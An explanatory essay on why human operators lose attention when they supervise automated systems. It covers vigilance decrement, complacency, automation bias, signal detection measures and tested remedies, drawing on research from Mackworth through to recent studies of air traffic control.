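# Keeping human operators attentive in human-AI teams: mutual adaptation and explanation

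## What supervising an automated system asks of a person

Human-AI teaming is the study of work that a person and an automated system do together. In much of this work, the machine acts and a person, called the operator, supervises it and may step in. For example, a pilot watches an autopilot, a driver watches a car that steers itself, or a programmer watches a software agent edit code. The operator is there mainly for when the machine gets something wrong. A good machine rarely does, and people are poor at noticing rare events, so psychologists and engineers have spent decades studying how to keep operators attentive.

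An air traffic controller sits at a radar screen and keeps the aircraft in her sector apart. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reports that a controller in a busy sector tracks radar returns, follows trajectories, talks to pilots, takes in weather data and coordinates with neighbouring sectors all at once, on shifts that regularly exceed six hours. An automated assistant can look ahead for conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to come too close) and alert her when it finds one. She still has to watch both the traffic and the assistant, understand what the aircraft are doing, judge whether an alert (or the absence of one) is right, and intervene by radio while there is time.

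In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested an aid of this kind on experienced controllers in a simulator. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less to do. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than controllers working by hand.

The "understand" part of the job is called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of controllers' working hours, similarly describes controllers as perceiving, comprehending and anticipating the flight paths of many aircraft, and using that picture to decide and act. A controller can lose any one of the three while keeping the others. For example, she may see two aircraft and know their headings but not have worked out that they will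 meet in four minutes.

In supervisory control, a machine acts while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. This supervision takes two forms, which fail differently. If the controller approves each action, the assistant proposes a new heading and nothing changes until she accepts it. If she is "on the loop", as engineers call it, she watches while the assistant issues the heading itself, and it takes effect unless she stops it. An inattentive approver either delays the action or accepts it without checking, while an inattentive watcher lets faults through by doing nothing. Approval is not always practical. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that in cybersecurity a machine may have to act before a person could respond. Developers of AI coding agents choose between the same two forms of supervision when they decide which actions need an approval prompt.

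An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of the system and are slow or unable to take over. The National Academies attribute this to lapses in monitoring, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine, and the lower engagement of operators who have little to do. Operators remain at least as important when automation becomes more capable, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983.

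### Five ways to miss a fault

Writers on automation often use "inattention" for several different things. The table separates five of them.

| Failure | Meaning | In the control room | What an observer would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Detection of rare signals falls, or responses slow, as time on watch grows | Late in her watch the controller misses a conflict that she would have caught in the first ten minutes | Hits fall or response times lengthen as the watch goes on |
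| Boredom | An unpleasant state of wanting to engage with the task and failing to | On a quiet night shift she is restless and watches the clock, but still catches every conflict | She reports tedium; detection may hold steady |
| Complacency | Checking a system less than its chance of failure warrants | She stops scanning for conflicts because the assistant has always found them | Few glances at the radar picture, at any point in the shift |
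| Automation bias | Following a machine's advice over other available evidence | The assistant recommends a climb, the radar shows traffic above, and she orders the climb | She acts on wrong advice with the contrary evidence on her screen |
| Rubber-stamping | Approving a machine's output without examining it | She accepts twenty proposed reroutes in a minute | Approvals come faster than anyone could read; bad proposals pass as easily as good ones |

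Complacency is hard to identify in practice because its definition needs a standard for how much checking is enough. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, sets three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. It is unclear what the norm should be for a controller whose assistant errs once a year. If she seldom checks it, spends the time on other traffic and misses the one failure, she may have divided her attention sensibly and been unlucky. Researchers have often counted any missed or late detection as complacency without setting a norm, but such a detection doesn't by itself show that the person checked too little.

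Complacency also differs from the vigilance decrement in when it appears. The decrement grows with time on watch, but an operator who has had months of good experience with a machine may check it too little from the first minute. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it.

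Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate them by the type of machine error, with missing advice revealing complacency and incorrect advice triggering automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* counts both errors of omission (not acting because the aid raised no alarm) and errors of commission (acting on bad advice) as automation bias, and treats bias and complacency as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. The first distinction is easier to use in an experiment, since a researcher can stage a silent failure or a wrong recommendation.

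Rubber-stamping and automation bias can leave the same record, a logged approval of something wrong. An operator with automation bias may have seen the other aircraft on the radar and followed the machine's recommendation anyway, while an operator who was rubber-stamping never looked. A clearer radar display might help the first operator a little but wouldn't help the second.

Aich and colleagues distinguish workload, the demand of a task at a given moment, from fatigue, a cumulative loss of capacity. They note that controllers disengage when they have too little to do and lose precision when they have too much, and that current monitoring systems do not reliably tell the two apart.

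### Sensitivity and criterion

An operator may catch fewer faults late in a watch than early on without having become worse at seeing them. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains how this can happen.

As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, set it out, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. Real signals tend to give more evidence than noise does, but the two overlap, so they form two bell curves along one axis. The observer picks a point on the axis and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. A report is a hit if the signal was there and a false alarm if it was not. Two numbers then describe the observer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations: how well the person tells signal from noise. The criterion, c, is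 where the person has put the cut-off: how much evidence they want before speaking up. If both curves have the same spread,

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A c of zero means no lean either way, and a positive c means reluctance to report.

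Suppose that early in her watch the operator reviews 220 of the machine's decisions, 20 of them faulty. She flags 18 of the faults (90%) and wrongly flags 10 of the 200 sound decisions (5%), which gives d′ ≈ 2.9 and c ≈ 0.2. Later, on a similar batch, she flags 15 faults (75%) and only 2 sound decisions (1%), which gives d′ ≈ 3.0 and c ≈ 0.8. Her ability to tell faulty decisions from sound ones (d′) has barely changed, but she now needs more evidence before she flags one (c). She misses five faults instead of two, though her total number of mistakes falls from 12 to 7. Whether she is doing a worse job depends on how serious a missed fault is compared with a false alarm, and in air traffic control it is much more serious.

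If an operator's sensitivity has dropped, she needs a clearer display or signals that are easier to tell from noise. If only her criterion for reporting a signal has moved, the display may be fine, and it would make more sense to change how often she expects a signal or the penalty for a false alarm.

When false alarms are rare, however, as they are with careful operators, one more or one fewer can change d′ noticeably. With one false alarm in the later batch instead of two, d′ is about 3.3; with three, it is about 2.8. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of 75 years of this research, repeats Swets and Kristofferson's 1970 advice to aim for a false-alarm rate above 2%, and the rate in this example is only 1%. A worse problem arises when false alarms are near zero from the start. An operator who grows more cautious should have fewer hits and fewer false alarms,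 but her false alarms cannot fall below zero. Only her hits fall, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity even though her sensitivity has not changed.

The theory also doesn't account for an operator who isn't looking. Suppose that she keeps her early standard of work but spends a sixth of the watch gazing out of the window. She makes no hits or false alarms during that time, so her totals drop to 15 hits and about 8 false alarms. The formulas then give d′ ≈ 2.4 and c ≈ 0.5, which would normally mean that she had become less able and more cautious, although neither is true. Klein and Feltmate point to a large data set in which this seems to have happened. When researchers analysed it with a method that allowed for lapses, they found evidence of lapses rather than of a fall in sensitivity.

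### Measuring attention

Investigators cannot reconstruct an operator's attention after the event. Aich and colleagues observe that a lapse leaves no deviation in the logs and no anomaly in the radio record, so an investigator can see that a controller missed a conflict but not what she was attending to at the time. Researchers therefore have to measure attention during the watch, and none of their methods is entirely satisfactory.

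The most direct way to measure an operator's attentiveness is to plant faults and count how many the operator catches. This tests fault detection itself, but it needs enough faults to count, and adding faults changes the job. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets between 2% and 36% and found that people made more hits and more false alarms when targets were common. A test that plants a fault every ten minutes is therefore a poor guide to how an operator will perform when real faults occur every ten months.

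Eye trackers are the obvious tool for detecting complacency because they record where the operator looks and for how long. They can't detect when someone is looking at the right part of the screen but thinking about something else, and they don't measure listening.

Measuring response time is useful because operators can slow down even when they still catch everything. It does not show why they slowed, since a drop in sensitivity and a stricter criterion both have that effect. Researchers often combine it with a secondary task, a small extra job that indicates how much attention the operator has to spare. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate recount, people watched a clock-like dial for double steps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Over the session they missed more double steps and responded to the light more slowly, and a 30-second break every five minutes markedly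 reduced both effects. But a secondary task alters what the researcher wants to observe, because it either competes with the main task or makes a dull watch more stimulating.

Physiological measures need no response from the operator. Brain recordings (EEG) show more power in the slow theta and alpha rhythms as vigilance declines. Aich and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of vigilance in air traffic control and similar work, 20 of which trained a model to recognise states such as low vigilance, fatigue or high workload. Reported accuracy ranged from 64% to 100%, but these figures are less impressive than they sound because most of the studies were small, ran in simulators and tested the model on the same people who had supplied its training data. In one high-fidelity simulation, a model's performance dropped markedly on people it had not been trained on. Heart measures were inconsistent even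 in the direction of change. No study validated a predictive model on live operations, so for now a supervisor would be unwise to treat such a reading as more than weak evidence.

The remaining option is to ask operators how they feel. Questionnaires on sleepiness and workload are easy to administer, and because boredom is a feeling, there is hardly any other way to measure it. But a controller may not notice that her attention has drifted. The question also interrupts her, which may itself restore her attention. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that a telephone call could be enough to revive a flagging watchkeeper.

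### What the machine might do about it

Designers can also help keep operators attentive by changing how the machine behaves. Adaptive automation adjusts its own share of the work according to the task or the operator's state, while adaptable automation lets the operator adjust it. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, a paper on keeping air traffic controllers in the loop, describes an adaptive system that estimates a controller's vigilance from EEG and eye tracking and adjusts the level of automation to match.

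In mutual adaptation, the person and the machine each change their behaviour in response to the other. The assistant might pass more routine conflicts to the controller when her scanning slows. She might also learn which kinds of traffic it handles badly and watch those more closely.

Designers can also change the information the system gives the operator. Transparency is a continuing display of what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. An explanation covers why the system produced one particular output, such as why it recommended a climb to one aircraft rather than a turn to the other.

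It is not obvious that the machine can help its supervisor stay attentive in any of these cases. The National Academies point out that greater transparency helps only once the person is paying attention to the system. A controller who has stopped looking at the assistant will not see its explanations.

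## Why people miss rare events on long watches

During the Second World War, British aircrews used airborne radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. A U-boat appeared as a blip on the screen, and an observer could go a whole flight without seeing one. The observers were thoroughly trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of research up to 1991, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, with the practical aim of finding out how long a watch should last.

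Mackworth published the results of his "Clock Test" in 1948. In the test, as Shalev (2022) describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report it. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so there was roughly one skip every 100 to 150 steps. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

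*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in many tasks. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes.

Mackworth also tried some variations. Performance recovered completely after the half-hour break. Another group had to listen for a telephone while watching the clock, and did worse overall. Their detection rose sharply after an hour, when a call encouraged them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to be on high alert there and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference.

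### Four explanations

According to the underload account, people miss rare events because long, quiet watches are monotonous. The monotony lowers their arousal (general level of alertness), and their attention drifts from the task. If this is right, people should do worst when little is happening, and almost any stimulation should help.

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews took nearly the opposite view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). They argued that watching for a rare signal uses up limited mental resources faster than the person can replace them. On this account, often called overload or resource depletion, performance should decline fastest when the task is most demanding, and people should need rest to recover.

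A third explanation is mind wandering, in which attention drifts to thoughts unrelated to the task. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (McGarry, Neilson and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the successor to an older theory that monotony makes people absent-minded. It also describes a hybrid, resource-control theory, in which people's control over their attention weakens and more of it goes to daydreams. Either version implies that misses should occur during lapses in attention, and that people should report more stray thoughts as they miss more signals.

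Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed a fourth explanation in 2013. Attention given to one task is unavailable for anything else, so watching a dial has an opportunity cost, which is whatever else the person could have been doing or thinking about. They argued that the feeling of mental effort tracks the value of those alternatives. When an hour of watching has produced almost nothing, the alternatives look better and the person gives the watch less attention. If they are right, a reward should restore performance without rest, and a phone within reach should make it worse.

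The best evidence for depletion comes from the pace of the task. In most vigilance experiments, signals appear among a stream of routine events, like the single steps of Mackworth's pointer. When researchers speed up the stream, people miss more signals and their performance falls more steeply. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that this happens even when signals make up the same share of events, so the effect isn't only due to each event being less likely to be a signal. A faster stream also does more harm when people must compare each event with a standard held in memory than when all the information is on the screen. If people missed signals only because too little was happening, a faster stream should have helped.

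Watchkeepers also find the work hard. They rate its workload near the top of the scale on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, and generally higher than people rate mental arithmetic. In a three-hour experiment, levels of the stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline rose in people doing a dull visual watch, as they did in people doing a hectic task with buttons, levers and pedals. These findings don't fit well with the idea that watchkeepers are half asleep. But the high workload scores came mainly from mental demand and frustration, and a bored person who isn't allowed to leave would presumably report frustration too. The ratings are therefore good evidence that watching is stressful, but weaker evidence that it drains a mental resource.

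Mackworth's telephone message is a problem for depletion theory because it revived people who had not rested. Rewards have a similar effect. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, cite an experiment in which paying people by results improved their performance in a vigilance task and kept them engaged longer, and a driving study in which a game that rewarded good driving delayed fatigue and reduced drifting out of lane. Encouragement may let people draw on a reserve, but the theory would then need to specify the size of that reserve in advance, and Chong and Baldwin complain that after decades of research nobody has clearly defined the resource itself. It is unlikely to be fuel in any simple sense, since the brain uses almost the same amount of energy at rest as during a task.

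The same experiments are only partly good news for the opportunity-cost account. It explains the telephone message and the rewards easily. It has more trouble with the danger zone, where Mackworth gave people a reason to think that watching had become more valuable and they did no better. (They also had a second display to look at, which may have cancelled any benefit.)

Chong and Baldwin describe a study of people monitoring a simulated self-driving car. Over the session, participants' pupils shrank, a sign of falling arousal, and their responses to sounds slowed. They also reported more mind wandering at the end. These changes fit the underload account as well as they fit the mind-wandering account, and because they happened together, it is hard to tell which caused which. Klein and Feltmate point to evidence of lapses, which shows that people sometimes stop attending to the task altogether,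 but not why.

All four accounts predict the recovery after a break, probably Mackworth's best-known result, so it doesn't help to choose between them. None of them easily explains both the harm done by a fast pace and the benefit of a phone call, so more than one process is probably involved. The processes may also differ from person to person. McGarry and colleagues warn that a group's average curve may not describe any individual in it.

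### Seeing less or reporting less

These accounts also bear on a long dispute about whether watchkeepers become less sensitive to signals or only change their criterion for reporting one. If mental resources run out, people should become worse at telling signals from noise, but in many experiments they don't. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that false alarms usually decline along with hits, while d′, the measure of sensitivity, often holds steady, so mainly the criterion changes.

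Operators have a sensible reason to adopt a stricter criterion during a watch. A newcomer doesn't know how often signals will appear and may expect too many. After half an hour of seeing almost none, she has a better estimate and so more reason to judge a doubtful flicker to be noise. If so, part of the vigilance decrement is learning. This learning also helps explain why people who practise with frequent signals later do better than people who practise with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the later test.

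Sensitivity does appear to fall in some tasks, mainly those where signals are hard to tell from noise, events come quickly and the person has to remember what a signal looks like. But David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses could be artefacts of false-alarm rates too close to zero, which also make d′ misleading for careful operators. An air traffic controller does one of these harder tasks when she compares each aircraft's altitude with a clearance she remembers, so designers choosing a remedy for her need to know whether her sensitivity really falls.

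### Is the task to blame?

In his 2013 paper *In Search of Vigilance*, the psychologist Peter Hancock argued that researchers and engineers create the vigilance decrement themselves. He called it iatrogenic, a medical term for an illness caused by treatment. People can attend for hours to things that interest them. In a vigilance task, someone else compels them to watch a poor display, at a pace they can't control, for a signal they don't care about. Hancock attributed their declining performance to the design of the task rather than to a fixed limit of human attention.

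Much of the older evidence supports him. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals, and their performance declines less, when the signals stand out more from the background. In one experiment with sounds, researchers raised the volume halfway through the watch, and detection improved for the rest of the session. Signals are also easier to catch when they stay visible for longer, up to about four seconds, and when they come at regular intervals. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people could detect the signal at the outset.

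One reply to Hancock is that the decline appeared over the Bay of Biscay before anyone had studied it in a laboratory. It has also appeared in a fairly realistic military task, in which soldiers stood in a foxhole for three hours of simulated sentry duty and fired at pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. Over time, they detected the targets more slowly and their mood shifted from vigour to fatigue. The researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Hancock could fairly answer that people also designed the radar set and the sentry's rota.

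A more serious difficulty is that some signals cannot be made conspicuous. A device that detected every submarine and flashed a bright light would make the observer unnecessary. If the device is fallible, the observer has to supervise it, and the rare event becomes a submarine that it fails to detect, which causes no flash. Hancock is right that designers too often blame the person when better design could remove a great deal of unnecessary watching, but design can't easily remove the watching that is needed because the machine is fallible.

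### Busier jobs

Most operators monitor more than one dial, and research on more complicated displays gives conflicting results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people monitored three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. In another series of experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and showed little or no decline. They still missed signals throughout, however, so a lack of decline does not necessarily mean good performance. Practice may explain some of the disagreement. In one experiment, people trained over several hundred trials until they could detect the signals almost automatically, and their performance then stayed stable for the whole watch.

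Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people do two tasks at once for about 12 minutes. Letters appeared on one screen, and participants pressed a foot pedal for every letter except X. On a second screen, they used a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a moving target. The gap between letters varied from one to four seconds, which let the researchers test different predictions. Overload should make performance decline when letters come quickly, and underload should do so when they come slowly. If opportunity cost is responsible, people should keep doing one part of the job well and get worse at another.

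In the first experiment, participants kept responding to the right letters but became slower over time, however quickly the letters came. In the second, where participants had extra practice at steering, their steering got steadily worse. Their foot responses slowed only when letters came far apart, which looks like underload. When letters came quickly, their responses stayed fast, but they caught slightly fewer letters towards the end. Their sensitivity improved early on and then levelled off. Rann and Almor conclude that overload, underload and opportunity cost all contribute.

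That reading is reasonable, but if each result can be matched to one of three theories afterwards, the study is a weak test of all three. The discussion of the second experiment also doesn't match its results. Rann and Almor describe a steady fall in correct responses at the slow pace, but the curve is flat. In the first experiment, people's performance was most stable with a two-second gap, which the researchers suggest may be a "sweet spot" between too much and too little to do. They dropped that gap from the second experiment, so nobody yet knows whether the result would hold up.

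The larger limitation is that nothing in the task was rare. Four letters in five required a response, and even X came up about once in five, so the study can't show how a busy operator would cope with a fault that occurs once a month. It does show that performance can slip within minutes in a fairly busy job, and that one part of it can slip while another holds steady. An employer who tracked only correct responses would have missed that steering got worse.

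### Boredom

Boredom grows during a watch. In a 1977 experiment, people monitored a simulated air traffic control radar for an hour, looking for aircraft that had left their assigned altitude. By the end they felt less attentive and more bored, irritated, strained and tired than at the start.

Mary Cummings and colleagues studied a much longer and quieter task in 2013. Participants supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours and had to step in only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted almost half the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second best scored only about 1% lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session. He checked the vehicles periodically and paid just enough attention to help the automation when necessary.

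His success suggests that an operator can be distracted for long stretches without much harm, as long as they check at the right times. Checking every few minutes works if a problem can wait that long, but a driver whose car is drifting towards a barrier has only a second or two to react.

It is much less clear whether boredom itself causes misses. Bored people miss signals, but they have usually also been watching for a long time, at a low level of arousal, with few signals to find, and any of these could be responsible. A proper test would change how bored people are without changing the task. In the closest experiment in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, researchers gave watchkeepers brief whiffs of scented air, including peppermint. These watchkeepers detected more signals than people who got plain air, but they found the task just as demanding and felt just as stressed. So detection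 can improve while the experience stays equally unpleasant. Boredom could still cause misses, and may well do so indirectly by leading people to look at their phones. But the result does mean that a supervisor shouldn't assume that a cheerful operator is watchful or that a bored one is missing signals.

### When the target is almost never there

An operator can miss rare things even at the start of a shift, because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, a task resembling airport baggage screening. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it occurs when the picture stays on the screen until the person decides, and it isn't caused by time on watch.

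One reason is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Another is that their criterion becomes stricter, and signal detection theory shows how strong this effect could be. For an observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of pictures that contain a target. Suppose that d′ is 3. With targets in half of the pictures, c is 0 and the observer misses about 7% of them. With targets in 1%, c rises to about 1.5 and she misses about half. Over 1,000 bags, 10 of which contain a weapon, this stricter criterion gives her about 5 misses and 1 false alarm. Had she stayed at zero, she would have had fewer than 1 miss but about 66 false alarms. By her own standard the stricter criterion is far better, since it cuts her mistakes from about 67 to 6.

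To an airport, a missed bomb is vastly worse than an unnecessary bag search. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence goes back to zero. But a screener experiences false alarms every day, as queues and annoyed passengers, and may never experience the consequences of a miss. This pushes her towards a stricter criterion than her employer wants.

Researchers have disagreed about how much of the effect is real. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in 2007 that many of the misses happened because people had got used to answering "no" and pressed the wrong key. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group responded with harder searches, in which people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct their answers. A "go back" button is therefore worth having on any system with a repetitive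 approval step, but it can't help someone who never noticed the target.

### Remedies tested on watchkeepers

Breaks are the remedy that has been studied longest. A half-hour break restored people completely in Mackworth's study, and 30-second pauses also helped in the early experiment that Klein and Feltmate recount. What people do in the break may not matter much. In an experiment that McGarry and colleagues reanalysed, 32 volunteers watching a pressure gauge took a break of just under six minutes to look at pictures of either nature or cities, and the choice of pictures made no significant difference. The main drawback of breaks is that someone else has to keep watch during them. Breaks on a fixed timetable may also not come when the operator is flagging, so some engineers would rather detect a lapse from her eyes or brain activity.

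Other attempts to keep people alert have had mixed results. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) reviews many of them, including music, caffeine, chewing gum, drugs and weak electrical currents applied to the scalp. Background music raised detection in some visual tasks. Electrical stimulation improved detection in a simulated air traffic control task, but elsewhere it had no effect or made performance worse. The drug modafinil helped pilots stay alert, but several of those studies kept the pilots awake for well over a day, so they are better evidence about sleepiness than about the effects of a normal watch. The review favours the less conventional methods, but because the findings conflict so much and the review lists side effects and unknown long-term risks, an employer would do better to start with breaks.

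Feedback looks more promising. Al-Shargie and colleagues report that people perform better over time when they learn how many signals they have caught and how many false alarms they have raised. The benefit carries over to similar tasks and lasts after the feedback stops. In a 1965 clock test, feedback and amphetamine both reduced the decline, but feedback also improved sensitivity, while amphetamine left it unchanged. Outside a laboratory, though, nobody knows the right answers, so there is usually no one to tell a screener that she has let a weapon through.

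Planted targets avoid this problem. At many airports, software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. The system then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial if she flags it, or that she missed one if she doesn't. She gets feedback, her employer gets a measure of her performance, and she sees threats more often. The higher threat rate could matter a good deal. If one bag in 10,000 held a real threat, the observer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 3 and equal dislike of both errors, would set so strict a criterion that she caught only about 6% of threats. If planted images raised the rate to one in 50, she would catch about 58%, with roughly 26 false alarms in 10,000 bags. Real screeners are not ideal observers and certainly don't treat the two errors as equal, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

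In laboratory experiments in 2007, Wolfe and his colleagues tried several ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Several attempts failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. Because the practice changed people's criterion for reporting a target, it also led to more false alarms.

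The planted targets also have to resemble the real ones. In clock tests from the late 1950s and 1960s, adding artificial signals reduced the decline when they looked like the real signal and did nothing when they looked very different. This is manageable in baggage screening because security staff know roughly what guns and knives look like on an X-ray. It is harder for someone supervising a complex automated system, such as a programmer approving an AI agent's actions over a long session, because the most worrying faults may be ones nobody has seen before, so nobody can plant them.

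## Why reliable automation makes people watch less

Mackworth's watchkeepers had to find every signal themselves. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that it is often harder to supervise a machine, even though the operator only has to catch what the machine misses. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as power stations, where computers were taking over control from people, and drew some examples from aircraft cockpits.

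### What automation leaves to the operator

Her argument starts with the designer, who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from the computer requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level in a few actions, and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot and then overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may have become a beginner again. If the output starts to swing after she takes over, she will also struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or she is handling it badly.

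The operator also needs to understand the plant well enough to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge argued that people build this knowledge by controlling the process and seeing the results, and that they recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

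Even an operator who has kept her skills needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a computer in an emergency doesn't get that time. She has to act quickly on very little information, in conditions that are probably unusual, so she needs more skill than usual.

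The job is not much easier for an operator who only has to watch and call someone else if necessary. If the computer makes better decisions than she does, she has no clear standard for judging them. If it makes them faster than she can follow, she can only check whether the results look acceptable. The computer may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

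Bainbridge was sceptical of several easy remedies. An alarm can alert operators to a fault, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would keep operators busy, but they would stop trusting it. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

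*Ironies of Automation* is mostly reasoning, with few measurements, and it overstates at least one point. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Mackworth's results showed a drop of about 10% in that time, which is serious but far from making the job impossible. Bainbridge's account of lost skill has held up better, and researchers have since measured such losses in doctors. It also implies that the most successful automation, where people hardly ever step in, may require employers to spend the most on training.

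### The complacency experiments

Bainbridge assumed that operators stop monitoring a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided what they called the first empirical evidence that this harms performance. They ran two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment in more detail.

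In that experiment, 24 adults used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, a pointer drifted from its normal position 16 times. When the computer caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the drift and press a key. After ten seconds the fault disappeared, whether or not anyone had noticed it.

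For some participants, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of them, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For participants whose computer varied, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next, so both sets of participants had the same average number of faults left to find. Everyone did four half-hour sessions, and the computer stopped monitoring the gauges for the last 20 minutes.

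In the first ten minutes, the difference between constant and variable reliability wasn't statistically significant. In all 11 remaining blocks, people with the variable computer did significantly better. They soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among people with the constant one. For comparison, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants caught over 70% when they monitored the gauges by hand alongside the other two tasks. When the computer shut down completely, the constant-reliability group improved but still didn't catch up, although both groups had been equally good at the task during manual practice.

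People monitored the constant computer about equally well whether it caught 14 of the 16 faults or 9, with no significant difference between the two. They became complacent because its performance never changed, even though a computer that misses seven faults out of 16 isn't reliable in any ordinary sense. The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms a view of something when she first meets it, and if it behaves the same way each time, she never has a reason to revise that view. If a computer performs well for ten minutes and poorly for the next ten, she keeps having reasons to revise it.

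The same result could also be a sensible response to uncertainty. Someone whose computer sometimes gets much worse can't be sure how good it is at the moment, so she has reason to keep checking. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a fixed mindset. Reliability itself also appears to matter over a wider range. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people trusted a system more and monitored it less well as it became more reliable.

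The effect also depended on people having other tasks, which in these experiments were operating a joystick and managing fuel pumps. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when people only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the computer's reliability was constant or variable. This is only modest reassurance for someone whose sole job is monitoring, because the computer in these experiments failed every few minutes. A person waiting months for a failure also faces the problems of a long watch.

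### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey made this dependence on other tasks central to their 2010 review of complacency. They argue that an operator with several jobs gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling. If nothing goes wrong, she has no reason to change this, and each uneventful shift makes her more confident in the machine. She may watch more closely after noticing a failure, but not after missing one that has no consequences.

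Eye-tracking studies support this account. Gouraud and colleagues cite several in which operators looked at the raw information less often when using automation than under manual control. But attention involves more than where people look. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing them, and the monitoring problem remained. So a better layout may help less than designers hope.

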